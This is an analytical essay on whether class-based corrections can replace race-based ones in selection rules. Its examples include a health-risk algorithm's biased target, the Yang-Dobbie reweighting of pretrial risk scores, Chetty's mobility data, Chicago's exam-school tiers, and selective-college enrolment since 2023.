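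Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new target reduced this excess by 84 percent.

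Neither a racial nor a class-based adjustment was necessary, because the gap came from an error that a better target could largely remove. Data on race were needed only for the audit. A poor white patient who had missed appointments for lack of transport should also benefit from the new target. The usual corrections might have done harm. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 14.1 percent of those whom the cost model ranked highest, so enforcing demographic parity would have removed some Black patients from that group. Adding neighbourhood deprivation as a predictor of cost could have lowered the scores of people in poor areas, if they spend less than equally ill people elsewhere.

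### When there is no better target

The fault in the health algorithm is usually called *label bias*, which occurs when a developer trains a model on a distorted stand-in for the real target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether a target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' outcomes or needs, but a developer who answers no still has to find a better target.

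The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results, but even these are imperfect, because doctors cannot record a condition in someone they have not seen. Black patients made 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94. Courts are in a worse position because they want to predict crime but have records of arrests, which depend partly on policing.

In lending, the target may already be the right one, because banks want to know whether a borrower will repay and they record repayment directly. If Black borrowers default more often because they have less wealth, a more accurate measure of repayment will not close the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves point out that credit scores reflect inequalities in employment and pay.

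Opponents of group-based correction might suspect that choosing a target is just another way to choose a racial result. This is sometimes fair. Obermeyer and colleagues say that any of their three targets could be justified, and a developer who tried ten targets and kept the one with the best racial balance would be doing much the same as the bank did with its 24 points. But the health programme would have good reason to predict illness even if the change had lowered the Black share, because its main purpose is to keep sick people from getting worse, and evidence on such programmes shows that they do not reduce costs overall.

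### Taking race out of the weights

A developer can also leave the target alone and repair the weight that a model gives to each predictor. Yang and Dobbie, who teach law and public policy at Harvard, use a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had developed. They illustrate it with 100 invented defendants, half of them Black. Let M be the chance of missing a court date, let H be 1 for someone with a criminal record, and let B be 1 for a Black defendant:

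M = a + b·H + c·B

In the example, 80 percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white ones have a record. Black defendants are also more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same record. If the developer leaves B out, the model attributes some of that difference to H, and a record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk. This inflated weight counts against everyone with a record, most of whom are Black.

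The developer first estimates the equation with race included, so that b reflects only differences between people of the same race. A record now adds 54.1 points, and being Black adds 33.0. The developer then scores everyone, whatever their race, with B set to the population average, which is 0.5 here. The risks below follow from Yang and Dobbie's estimates.

| Defendant | Race included | Race left out | Everyone scored at the average |
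|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Black, no record | 37% | 11% | 20% |
| White, record | 58% | 82% | 74% |
| Black, record | 91% | 82% | 74% |

Two people who differ only in race get the same score in both of the last two columns, but a record counts against them less in the last column. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight widely used criminal-justice tools, none of which uses race. They tested their method on 264,379 New York City cases involving Black and white men whom judges had released before trial. Every predictor they examined was correlated with race, so excluding all proxies would have left none to use.

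If a court released the half of defendants with the lowest scores, 63.6 percent of those released would be Black under a model that used race, 69.5 percent under a model that left race out, and 70.4 percent under the two-step method. Applied across the city for the five years of the data, the two-step method would have released roughly 3,500 more Black defendants than the model that left race out, with 76 more missed appearances. That trade-off is very favourable, but the improvement is less than one percentage point, and it almost disappears if the court releases 90 percent of defendants. Black men made up 76 percent of the sample, so the method does not produce parity. Yang and Dobbie do not intend it to, and they regard any remaining gap as warranted.

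Strict opponents of racial classification will object to the first step. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz think the procedure discriminates explicitly, although it does so to prevent discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that race never affects how a person fares against someone otherwise identical, which is what the anticlassification principle is supposed to guarantee.

A more serious objection is that the method does not correct the records. If police stop Black men more often, more of them will have H = 1, whatever weight H carries. Yang and Dobbie accept this and know of no systematic way to fix it. They offer a variant that estimates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone, assuming that white defendants' records are less distorted. This changes how much an arrest counts, but unfair arrests remain on the record.

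The table also shows that the method miscalibrates scores. A white defendant without a record gets a score of 20 percent, although his risk under the full model is 4 percent. A court may accept that miscalibration in order to treat defendants alike, but a clinic should not, because scoring Asian patients as if they were of average race would again understate their risk of diabetes.

### Race and class in one rule

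Wilson eventually supported race-specific and class-based programmes together, and a selection rule can also use both race and class. The case for using both is that poverty and racial discrimination are different harms. A well-off Black applicant may have suffered discrimination, and a poor white applicant may have suffered poverty.

The bank with eight applicants could set four cut-offs, one for each race in each kind of area. It would then lend to A, D, E and F, the strongest applicants in their groups.

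| Rule | Loans | Black borrowers | Borrowers from deprived areas | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs by race | A, B, D, F | 2 | 1 | 3.15 |
| Bonus for deprived areas | A, E, F, G | 2 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Cut-offs by race and area | A, D, E, F | 2 | 2 | 2.96 |

Under the combined rule, D keeps the loan she lost under the area bonus, and E, who is white and lives in a deprived area, gets one too. No rule based on race alone or area alone can guarantee both results. The bank expects 0.19 fewer repayments than with cut-offs by race, because E replaces B.

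B can object to both the race target and the area target, because together they gave the loan to a less creditworthy applicant. H, the weakest applicant, still gets nothing, so Fishkin's point that preferences pass over the worst-off applies here too. Adding categories also makes the rule harder to run. Five racial groups and four income bands make 20 groups, each with its own cut-off, and some will be too small for reliable estimates.

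Yang and Dobbie's method can combine traits more cautiously. They show that a developer can include both race and gender when estimating the weights, then score everyone using the average value of each. A lender could presumably treat neighbourhood deprivation the same way, so that living in a poor area would not raise anyone's predicted risk of default. This would not give poor or Black applicants a preference or guarantee them any particular number of loans.

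### Correcting by class, auditing by race

An institution can instead use class in its decisions and race only to check the results. This suits people who want to help poor applicants of every race but do not want any applicant's own race to affect the outcome. The check also reveals failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. When the bank in the example gave deprived areas a bonus of 11 points, it made no loans to Black applicants, and a bank that recorded only addresses would not have noticed.

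The audit cannot close the gap it finds. If the bank responds by raising the bonus until enough Black applicants qualify, it ends up at 24 points, refuses D, and faces the objection that race determined the bonus after all. The bank could instead look for a distorted target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or add wealth to a class measure that had counted only income. It can defend either change without mentioning race. If neither narrows the gap, the bank has to accept the disparity or correct for race openly.

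## Does class account for racial gaps in life prospects?

An institution that corrects by class and audits by race has to decide what to do about any racial gap that remains. The likely size of that gap depends on how strongly race still predicts outcomes among people of the same class. In the equation used earlier for Wilson's thesis, J = a + b·C − c·B, this is c, the difference in prospects between a white and a Black person with the same class position C. A rule that makes up for the effects of class will remove the racial gap if c is zero, because the gap then comes entirely from class, but it will leave part of the gap in place if c is large.

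Class can mean the class someone grew up in or the class they belong to now. Universities usually ask about childhood class, and banks about current class. The best evidence is on childhood class, because American researchers have linked parents' tax returns to those of their grown children.

### Children raised on the same income

In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2018) linked census and tax records for 20 million people born between 1978 and 1983, about 94 percent of the group they wanted to study. They averaged the parents' household income over five years between 1994 and 2000, and the children's over 2014 and 2015, when the children were in their thirties. They then ranked parents and children by income percentile within their own generations.

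White children whose parents were at the 25th income percentile reached the 45th on average, while Black children whose parents had the same income reached the 33rd. The gap was nearly as wide at every other level of parental income. Among children of the richest 1 percent, whose parents made $1.1 million a year on average, it was 12.4 percentiles. Of the children who grew up in the richest fifth of families, 41.1 percent of white children stayed there, compared with 18.0 percent of Black children. Another 16.7 percent of the Black children fell to the poorest fifth.

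If parental income were all that mattered, the racial gap would fade quickly. A difference of 10 percentiles between two sets of parents goes with a difference of only about 3.5 between their children, so an inherited gap would shrink to 35 percent of its size in one generation and 12 percent in two. A gap among children of equally rich parents stops this from happening. Call that gap g, and let β be the share of a difference in parents' ranks that passes to the children. The overall racial gap then settles at about

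g / (1 − β)

With g at 13 percentiles and β at 0.3, the long-run gap is about 18.6 percentiles. Chetty and colleagues let β differ by race and got 19.2, while the actual gap among the children was 20.9. These mobility rates would therefore eventually produce nearly all of the present gap even if the groups had started with equal incomes. This makes "class or race" a slightly misleading choice, since the racial gap in one generation becomes the next generation's starting class gap. The calculation assumes that mobility rates stay the same, and more recent data suggest that they have changed.

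The result also varies by group. Hispanic children whose parents were at the 25th percentile reached the 43rd, close to the white figure, so parental income accounts for most of the gap between Hispanic and white adults. American Indian children did about as badly as Black children. Asian children did much better than white children from families with the same income, but only if their mothers were immigrants.

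### Sons and daughters

Household income includes a spouse's earnings, and Black adults marry much less often than white adults. When Chetty and colleagues counted only each person's own income, the Black-white gap at equal parental income fell from about 13 percentiles to 5. The 5-percentile figure combines men and women. Among people whose parents had the same income, Black men ranked about 10 percentiles below white men, while Black women ranked about one percentile above white women.

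Without any controls, the racial gaps were 17.6 percentiles for men and 4.8 for women. Parental income accounts for less than half of the gap for men and all of it for women.

Black men's wages were lower, but the difference in employment was more striking. Black men whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income were 18.9 percentage points less likely to work in a given year than white men whose parents had similar incomes. Black men whose parents were at the 75th percentile worked at about the same rate as white men whose parents were at the 9th. Prison accounts for some of this. On the day of the 2010 census, 21 percent of Black men from the poorest families were in prison or jail, compared with 6.4 percent of white men from equally poor families. But hardly any sons of the richest 1 percent were incarcerated, and the Black sons in that group still earned 10.2 percentiles less than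 the white sons.

The finding for women applies only to their own incomes, compared at the same level of parental income. Black women's own incomes still lag white women's on average because they grow up in poorer families, and their household incomes lag further because fewer of them marry and Black men earn less. Among women whose parents were at the 25th income percentile, Black women were also 2.8 percentage points less likely than white women to attend college. A model that used parental income instead of race might lose little accuracy in predicting women's own earnings, but it would overestimate Black men's earnings and the household incomes of Black men and women.

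### Families with equal incomes and unequal wealth

Some of the racial gap that remains after comparing people with similar incomes could reflect class differences that income doesn't measure, most obviously differences in wealth. In the Federal Reserve's latest Survey of Consumer Finances, median wealth in 2025 was $332,100 for white households and $36,800 for Black households. Three years earlier, the medians were $311,900 and $49,100, according to a Pew Research Center article (DeSilver, 2026). The Black median therefore fell from 16 to 11 percent of the white median. This ratio has moved between about 6 and 16 percent since 1989 without a steady trend.

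The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that Black families' incomes also fell, although the median for all families rose by 7 percent. The wealth figures compare households regardless of income, so they overstate the gap between Black and white families that earn the same. Chetty and colleagues cite research that finds a wealth gap even at equal incomes. Wilson was right in 2011 that income does not capture differences in assets, but whether those differences explain children's outcomes is a separate question.

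Chetty and colleagues tested this by controlling for more and more of the parents' characteristics. The figures below are for men's own incomes. Each family row adds to the controls in the row above, while the neighbourhood rows control only for parental income and place.

| What the comparison holds equal | Gap in percentiles, parents at the 25th percentile | Gap in percentiles, parents at the 75th percentile |
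|---|---|---|
| Parental income | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| Also parents' marital status | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| Also parents' education | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Also home value and other signs of wealth | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Also total wealth (estimated) | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Parental income and census tract | 7.7 | – |
| Parental income and census block | 7.0 | 7.9 |

The census records did not include total wealth, only home ownership, home value, mortgage payments and the number of vehicles. Using the Survey of Consumer Finances, the researchers calculated that these items capture 64 percent of the racial wealth gap at equal income. Holding these items equal lowered the gap among poorer families by 0.7 percentiles, so holding total wealth equal would lower it by about 1.1 percentiles (0.7 divided by 0.64), from 9.1 to 8.0.

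This step assumes that a dollar of savings or shares helps a child as much as a dollar of observed wealth. It might help more, since parents can spend savings on college fees or a deposit for a flat. But low-income families hold most of their wealth in homes and cars, so the assumption matters less for them. The gap was also similar among families who did not own a home. Wealth would have to affect sons' earnings in some quite different way to account for the remaining gap of eight percentiles. It could still matter a great deal for other outcomes, such as whether someone with an unexpected bill misses a loan payment.

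### Boys on the same block

Neighbourhood explains more of the racial gap than wealth does. Kahlenberg and Shannon pointed out that comparing families by income leaves out a large difference in surroundings. Chetty and colleagues compared Black and white boys whose parents had the same income and who grew up in the same census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, and then on the same census block, which has about 50. Among boys from poorer families, the gap in adult income fell from 10.0 percentiles to 7.7 within tracts and 7.0 within blocks. The researchers estimated that white boys from such families went on to earn more than Black boys in nearly 99 percent of tracts.

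They also compared boys on the same block without considering their parents' incomes, and the gap fell from 17.6 percentiles to 9.8. A boy's block therefore accounts for about as much of the racial gap as his parents' income does. The two overlap a good deal because income helps parents buy a home in a better area, so adjusting for both removes only a little more of the gap than adjusting for one.

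No comparison in the table controls for both family wealth and block. If the two reductions were added together, about five percentiles of the original ten-percentile gap would remain. The actual remaining gap is probably larger, because houses on the same block tend to be worth similar amounts, so the two reductions partly overlap.

Both Black and white boys did better in areas with little poverty, but white boys gained more, so the gap was 2.5 percentiles wider in the least poor areas than in the poorest. A correction by neighbourhood deprivation would not help a Black applicant from a comfortable area, even though the gap between him and his white neighbours is larger than it would be in a poor area. The admissions model described earlier, in which race makes no difference within a region, would describe men's earnings poorly.

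### People born between 1978 and 1992

*Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a partly different group of researchers, used records on 57.2 million people born up to 1992 and measured their household income at age 27. It compared the class gap, which is the difference in this income between white people from high-income and low-income families, with the race gap, which is the difference between white and Black people from low-income families.

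| | Born in 1978 | Born in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Class gap among white people | $10,383 | $13,202 |
| Race gap among people from low-income families | $12,994 | $9,521 |

The race gap was larger than the class gap for people born in 1978, but smaller for those born in 1992. This reversal is the best recent evidence for Wilson's claim that class has become more important than race. Which gap is larger is partly arbitrary, though, because the class gap would have been larger if the researchers had compared families further apart in income. The direction of change depends less on that choice.

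The details fit Wilson's argument less well. In 2011 Wilson still described a deepening economic split among Black Americans, but Chetty and colleagues found that the income gap between Black people from high- and low-income families narrowed slightly, from about $9,100, between those born in 1978 and those born in 1992. Those from low-income families made about $1,400 more if they were born in 1992 than if they were born in 1978, while those from high-income families gained less. The race gap among people from high-income families started at about $14,300 and hardly changed. The estimates for high-income Black families are less reliable because there are fewer such families, but they don't suggest that class came to matter more among Black Americans over these years.

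More than half of the narrowing in the race gap among low-income families came from a fall of about $2,000 in white people's average income. A smaller gap is consistent with a weaker effect of race, but it can also mean that poor white people have lost some of what once protected them.

Black people born in 1992 to low-income families still made only about 70 percent as much as white people from such families. The Harvard Gazette's *Economic prospects brighten for children of low-income Black Americans, study finds* (2024) reports that, among people from the poorest fifth of families, Black people born in 1978 were 14.7 percentage points more likely than white people to remain in the poorest fifth. For those born in 1992, the difference was 4.1 points. But the chance that a Black child from the poorest fifth would reach the richest fifth did not improve.

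Age 27 is early to judge a career. If Thomas is right that discrimination in promotion widens the gap over time, the gap between these people will be larger at 45. The trend in the gap is more reliable than its size, because the study measured everyone at the same age. The figures also combine men and women and include spouses' earnings, so they do not show whether the gap in men's own earnings has narrowed.

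### Credit scores

Banks do not normally ask about parental income when judging who will repay. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census data and found large differences in credit scores by race, class and home town. The differences appear by age 25 and last throughout life, mainly because some groups miss more payments as young adults.

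The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* reports that the racial gap in credit scores remains after adjustment for income. Credit trouble usually starts with small debts, such as a phone or utility bill that goes to a collection agency, rather than with a mortgage or car loan. One plausible reason is that people whose relatives have no savings have nobody to borrow from in a bad month. If so, the racial wealth gap could matter more for credit than it seems to for earnings.

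Bakker and colleagues also studied people who moved as children to estimate the effect of where someone grows up. Time spent in a place during childhood accounts for about half of the differences in missed payments between home towns, and adult income explains only a small part of that effect. A bank that replaced race with income would therefore miss most of the effect, and one that used the deprivation of an applicant's current postcode would capture it only for people who had stayed near home.

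### What the remaining gap means

A developer can use these results to judge whether a class-based correction will close a racial gap, even without knowing why some of the gap remains after accounting for class. The cause matters when deciding how to address the remainder. Better data on class would help if the remainder reflects unmeasured class differences, but even perfect data on class would not remove a gap caused by discrimination.

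Unmeasured class differences may explain the remaining racial gaps, because one generation's income is only a rough guide to a family's position. None of the comparisons above includes grandparents' incomes, although Wilson thought they mattered. American counties where more people were enslaved in 1860 offered less upward mobility to children born more than a century later, which suggests that disadvantage can last far longer than the period income records cover.

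Some arithmetic shows how much error this explanation needs. Suppose that race has no effect of its own and that only true class matters. Let T be the racial gap with nothing held equal, and let λ be the share of the variation in recorded income, within each race, that reflects true class. A comparison of people with the same recorded income then leaves a gap of

(1 − λ) · T

This happens because a Black family and a white family with the same recorded income will still differ, on average, in true class. For men, T is 17.6 and the remaining gap is about 10, so λ would have to be 0.43, which means that more than half of the variation in a five-year average of family income would be irrelevant to class. That is a large share, though perhaps not an absurd one if class includes wealth, schools and grandparents.

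The explanation does not fit the results for women well. Brothers and sisters have the same parents, so λ must be the same for both. With T at 4.8, Black women should be about 2.7 percentiles behind white women from families with the same income, but they are slightly ahead. This can't be explained by boys suffering more from a poor background, since that would already be part of the larger T for men. Something else would have to raise Black women's earnings relative to white women's.

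Black women might earn about as much as white women by working longer hours, to make up for lower-earning husbands or for having none. But Chetty and colleagues found that Black and white women from families with the same income had similar wages and hours. The economist Derek Neal has suggested that white women who stay out of work could often have earned good wages, while Black women who do so could not. Chetty and colleagues doubt that this changes much, because wages were also similar among daughters of high-income parents, about 90 percent of whom had jobs. They argued that innate ability does not explain the racial income gap, because the gap differs between men and women even though Black boys and girls are about equally far behind white children in school tests. The difference between men and women is almost as strong evidence against hidden family wealth as an explanation.

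Discrimination can explain the pattern only if it falls mostly on men. That is plausible for policing and some kinds of hiring, but tax records do not show why an employer turned someone down. The most direct evidence in the mobility data comes from comparing areas with little poverty. Black men earned more and went to prison less often if they grew up in those areas where white residents showed less racial bias in psychological tests or internet searches. They also did better if they grew up where more low-income Black fathers lived with their children, whether or not their own father did. Both findings are correlations, and these areas may differ from others in many other ways.

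*Changing Opportunity* offers a third possible explanation, which owes a lot to Wilson's work on joblessness. It finds that parents' employment could explain why the race gap narrowed, while changes in family traits and the fortunes of whole areas could not. In Chetty and colleagues' account, children do better when more parents of the same race and class in their county have jobs, and the effect is stronger for children who move to such a community when they are younger. Employment among the parents of children in the same school year matters most, which suggests that the influence comes through people the child knows. Employment fell sharply among low-income white parents relative to low-income Black parents, and the incomes of their children later fell relative to those of low-income Black parents' children.

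If this is right, part of what looks like an effect of race is an effect of the class of the people someone grew up among. Two boys of different races on the same block may have different friends, whose parents have different chances of being in work, but an index that averages over everyone on the block gives both boys the same value. A better measure of class might account for some of the gap between them. To build it, a developer would need employment rates for parents of each race in each county, and each boy's race to choose which rate to apply.

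## How much of the protected group does a class-based rule reach?

A class-based rule would not help members of a disadvantaged racial group who aren't poor, even if the data on class were perfect. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, and 200 of them belong to a protected group. Of those 200, 60 are poor, as are 100 of the other 800 applicants. If the lender gives poor applicants a preference, members of the group make up 37.5 percent of those who benefit (60 of 160), compared with 20 percent of all applicants. But the preference does not help the group's other 140 members.

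Neither the 37.5 percent that a supporter of the rule can quote nor the 140 that a critic can quote shows whether the rule would close a racial gap, because that also depends on whom the lender approves now.

### Thirty approvals or 137

Suppose the lender currently approves 70 members of the group (35 percent) and 400 of the other applicants (50 percent), and refuses nearly all the poor. If it can use race, it closes the gap by approving 30 more members of the group. If it can use only poverty, and spreads the extra approvals evenly over the poor, most of them go to people outside the group and raise the very rate that the group has to catch up with. With y extra approvals, the two rates are equal when

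(70 + 0.375y) / 200 = (400 + 0.625y) / 800

which gives y ≈ 137. The lender then approves about 61 percent of each group, compared with 50 percent after the racial correction.

The general formula is short. Let p_a be the share of the group that is poor, p_b the share of everyone else that is poor, and Δ the gap in approval rates. If the lender approves a share t of the poor, the group's rate rises by t·p_a and the other rate by t·p_b, so closing the gap requires

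t = Δ / (p_a − p_b)

In the example, t is 0.15 / 0.175, or 86 percent. Since t cannot exceed 100 percent, the rule cannot close a gap that is wider than the difference between the two poverty rates. With n_a applicants in the group and n_b outside it, the class-based rule needs

(p_a + p_b · n_b / n_a) / (p_a − p_b)

times as many extra approvals as the racial one, which is 4.6 times here. The table keeps 1,000 applicants and a gap of 15 points, and changes the rest.

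| Group's share of applicants | Poor in the group | Poor among the rest | Share of the poor to approve | Extra approvals by class | Extra approvals by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 12.5% | 86% | 137 | 30 |
| 20% | 40% | 12.5% | 55% | 98 | 30 |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | Over 100% | Impossible | 30 |
| 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 86% | 122 | 15 |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% | 86% | 182 | 75 |

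A class-based rule comes closest to a race-based one when poverty is common in the protected group and rare elsewhere. The match is worst for small groups, because most poor applicants then belong to the majority.

The 137 approvals also do more than equalise approval rates between poor and better-off applicants. The lender would approve 86 percent of the poor, but only 50 percent of the group's better-off members and 57 percent of other better-off applicants. If it approved the poor at the same rate as better-off applicants, 56 percent, it would make about 90 extra approvals and leave a racial gap of five points. To close that gap, it has to approve the poor at a higher rate than the better-off.

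Assuming that extra approvals are spread evenly over the poor is generous to the class-based rule, since a lender would start with the poor applicants closest to its cut-off. If members of the group received only 30 percent of the extra approvals, closing the gap would take 240 extra approvals, and there are only 160 poor applicants. The UCLA figures suggest that this is a real risk, because Black applicants made up a much smaller share of low-income applicants with mid-range maths scores than of low-income applicants overall.

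The numbers are somewhat smaller when the total number of places is fixed. A university with 470 places and the same starting admission rates could equalise those rates by moving 24 places to the protected group. It would have to move about 106 if it instead gave places to poor applicants and took them at random from the people it would otherwise have admitted.

### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

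Chicago's public school system selects students for some of its high schools partly by an entrance exam. From 1980 to 2009 it used racial quotas, which limited white enrolment. In 2010 it switched to a neighbourhood-based formula that Kahlenberg designed.

The formula scores each of the city's roughly 800 census tracts on family income, single-parent households, home language, home ownership, adult education and the test results of local schools. The district then sorts the tracts into four tiers with about equal numbers of school-age children. Each school fills 30 percent of its places by applicants' scores alone and reserves 17.5 percent for each tier. Within each tier, places go to the applicants with the highest scores. Applicants' scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the entrance exam, earlier standardised tests and grades.

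Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, used 16,818 students' applications for 2013–14 to compare this system with others at the two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside. Unlike Fryer and colleagues, they had data on unsuccessful applicants too. With no preferences, 21 percent of Payton's students would have been Black or Hispanic. The tiers raised the share to 37 percent and lowered the average score from 99.1 to 98.0. Bonus points for race and for low family income could have produced the same mix of students with an average of 98.8, so nearly three quarters of the loss was avoidable. The results at Northside were similar.

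A single point on this scale matters because the number and quality of passes in college-level courses rise steeply among students who score above 95, and students below 90 typically pass few such courses. Payton's lowest admitted score was 89.0 under the tiers, but would have been 94.6 with the bonus points. The average gap between Black or Hispanic students and the rest was also wider under the tiers, at 3.2 points instead of 1.8, as Ray and Sethi's theory of colour-blind preferences had predicted.

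Ellison and Pathak measured efficiency by how far each plan spreads out the scores within a school. The standard deviation at Payton was 0.80 with no preferences, 1.29 with a racial preference that reached the tiers' level of diversity, and 2.71 with the tiers. Therefore only

(1.29 − 0.80) / (2.71 − 0.80) ≈ 26 percent

of the extra spread was necessary. Reweighting the neighbourhood data raised this to 41 percent. A machine-learning index that chose from about 150 neighbourhood variables, and also used each student's own low-income status, reached 56 percent. At Northside, no race-neutral plan they tried got beyond 37 percent.

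The tiers served poor students even less well. The table compares rules that all give Payton an average score of about 98.0. Low-income students here are those who qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches, as 86 percent of the district's eighth-graders do.

| Rule at Payton | Black or Hispanic students | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood tiers | 37% | 25% |
| 6.9 points for low income | 37% | 43% |
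| 6.4 points for being Black or Hispanic | 53% | 28% |
| 5 points for low income, 2.6 for being Black or Hispanic | 48% | 40% |

A purely racial bonus admits more low-income students than the tiers do. Ellison and Pathak explain that a student who scores 98 is unusual for a very poor tract, so her tract is a weak guide to her family's circumstances. Among such high scorers, being Black or Hispanic is still a better predictor of poverty than living in a poor tract. The second row suggests that the tiers fail to reach poor students because they use neighbourhoods, not because they use class. A bonus based on the student's own family income reaches many more poor students with the same average score, though it does no more for racial diversity.

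Replacing quotas with tiers had different effects at the two schools. Payton's Black share was 15 percent under the tiers, but would have been 28 percent under the old quotas, with almost the same average score and share of low-income students. At Northside, the tiers admitted more Hispanic and low-income students than the quotas would have. The quotas had capped only white enrolment, and Asian students had taken many of the remaining places.

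*Choice and Consequence*, by Angrist, Pathak and Zarate, found that attending an exam school brought the students favoured by the tiers no gain in reading and lowered their maths scores. These students had lower entry scores, but being less prepared than their classmates doesn't seem to be the cause, because the effects were much the same for applicants who were unlikely to benefit from the tiers. The findings also raise doubts about how much a place at these schools is worth.

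### Why simulations of college admissions disagree

Few American colleges have given class much weight, so researchers have simulated what would happen if they did. Reardon, Baker and colleagues modelled 40 colleges and 10,000 new students a year in *What Levels of Racial Diversity can be Achieved with Socioeconomic-Based Affirmative Action?* (2017). Students apply with imperfect information about the colleges and their own chances, and richer students apply to more colleges and can polish their applications. The top four colleges adopt an admissions preference after 15 simulated years, and the model runs for another 15.

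The researchers used data on students due to finish high school in 2004 to estimate that the most selective colleges gave Black and Hispanic applicants an advantage worth about 260 points on the 1,600-point SAT scale. They compared this with a class preference based on family income and parents' education and occupation. The strongest version gave 150 points for each standard deviation of disadvantage, so an applicant two standard deviations below the average would gain 600 points relative to one two standard deviations above it. Even this version produced only about half the racial diversity of the racial preference.

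The averages that Reardon and colleagues put into the model help to explain this result. The average Black student is about 0.42 units below the average white student on their scale of family resources and so gains roughly 63 points under the strongest class preference, but the average achievement gap between them is 183 points. Hispanic students are further behind in resources but closer in achievement, so they gain about 97 points against a gap of 157. When the four colleges combined the strongest class preference with a moderate effort to recruit Black and Hispanic applicants, Hispanic enrolment exceeded its level under the racial preference, but Black enrolment reached only about 80 percent of its level under that preference.

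Kahlenberg reached a more hopeful conclusion as an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions, the group that sued Harvard over its racial preferences. In *New Avenues for Diversity After Students for Fair Admissions*, he recalls running simulations with the economist Peter Arcidiacono which showed that Harvard could be about as racially diverse without racial preferences if it gave disadvantaged applicants a boost and dropped some preferences that mostly help wealthy white applicants. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, rejected such plans as inadequate. The appeals court that ruled for Harvard in 2020 noted that one such plan would have cut the Black share of the class by about a third.

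Part of the disagreement is about what "racially diverse" means. A college's combined share of Black and Hispanic students can stay the same while the Hispanic share rises and the Black share falls, and Reardon and colleagues' figures suggest that class preferences tend to shift enrolment this way.

The plans also changed more than the treatment of class. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describes one simulation that added a large class preference and ended preferences for race, for the children of alumni and staff, and for applicants on a special "dean's list". By one estimate, students in those non-racial categories made up nearly a fifth of Harvard's students in 2019. Ransom and Arcidiacono estimated that about three quarters of the white students admitted from these categories, or as recruited athletes, would have been rejected without the advantage. Ending such preferences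 frees many places at a college like Harvard, but the colleges in Reardon and colleagues' study have none to end. Some of the diversity in Kahlenberg's simulations therefore comes from ending preferences that help the rich, and a bank that gives no such help could not expect the same result from a class-based cut-off.

Harvard is also a single college that draws applicants from the whole country. In Reardon and colleagues' model, four colleges compete for the same students, and similar colleges without a preference become less diverse. If many universities copied Harvard's plan, each would probably gain less from it.

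Arcidiacono and Kinsler, who both worked for the plaintiffs, estimated that Harvard admitted typical Black applicants at more than four times the rate it would have if it had treated them as white. They also found that Harvard gave larger racial preferences to minority applicants from better-off families. Kahlenberg reports that nearly 72 percent of Harvard's Black, Hispanic and Native American students came from the most advantaged fifth of those populations. A class preference would therefore miss many of the students who had made Harvard racially diverse.

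### Enrolment from 2023 to 2026

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions gave colleges a reason to try class preferences, though few disclose how much weight they give to class. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, analysed federal enrolment data for autumn 2024. At the 85 colleges that accept a quarter of applicants or fewer, the number of Black first-year students fell by 18 percent in one year, to roughly 8,200, and the number of Hispanic first-year students fell by 4 percent. At the states' flagship universities, which are often less selective, Black enrolment rose by 6 percent. Some of the decline may reflect missing data. At highly selective colleges, about 2,300 more students than the year before chose not to give their race, and 16 colleges accounted for three quarters of that increase.

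The decline continued at the most selective colleges in 2025. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) found a smaller Black share than in 2023 at 25 of 27 elite institutions. The share of Princeton's students with Pell Grants rose from 22 to 25 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Associated Press figures that Kahlenberg and Shannon reproduce. But Princeton's Black share fell from 9 to 5 percent, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Recent Declines in Black First-Year Enrollments at Highly Selective Colleges and Universities*. Columbia's Pell share did not change, and its Black share fell from 20 to 13 percent.

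Harvard's Black share has fallen every year since the ruling. Muir (2026), in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*, reports that it was 18 percent in 2023 and 9.3 percent in autumn 2026. Since 2024 Harvard has excluded students who don't report their race from the calculation, which tends to raise the later percentages, so the change in method is unlikely to explain the fall. Harvard's progress on class has been modest. Its Pell share rose from 19 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in both 2025 and 2026, but the share of students who were the first in their family to attend college fell from 20 to 17 percent in the latest year.

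The Black share of students rose at some other colleges in 2026 and fell at others. Yale's fell from 12 to 10 percent, while Princeton's recovered to 8.4 percent. *Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) reports a rise from 3 to 9 percent in two years. *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) reports a fall from 7 to 5 percent in one year, although Duke's Pell share had risen from 17 to 22 percent between 2023 and 2025. *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University* (Wolfe, 2026) describes another decline.

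These figures are weak evidence of how a strong class preference would work. Colleges changed their test requirements, recruitment and financial aid during these years, and Kahlenberg and Shannon suspect that some became overcautious under pressure from the Trump administration. Congress also widened eligibility for Pell Grants, raising the number of eligible students nationally by about 4 percent. That is too little to explain the increase at Duke, but the share of students from low-income neighbourhoods at selective colleges has hardly changed.
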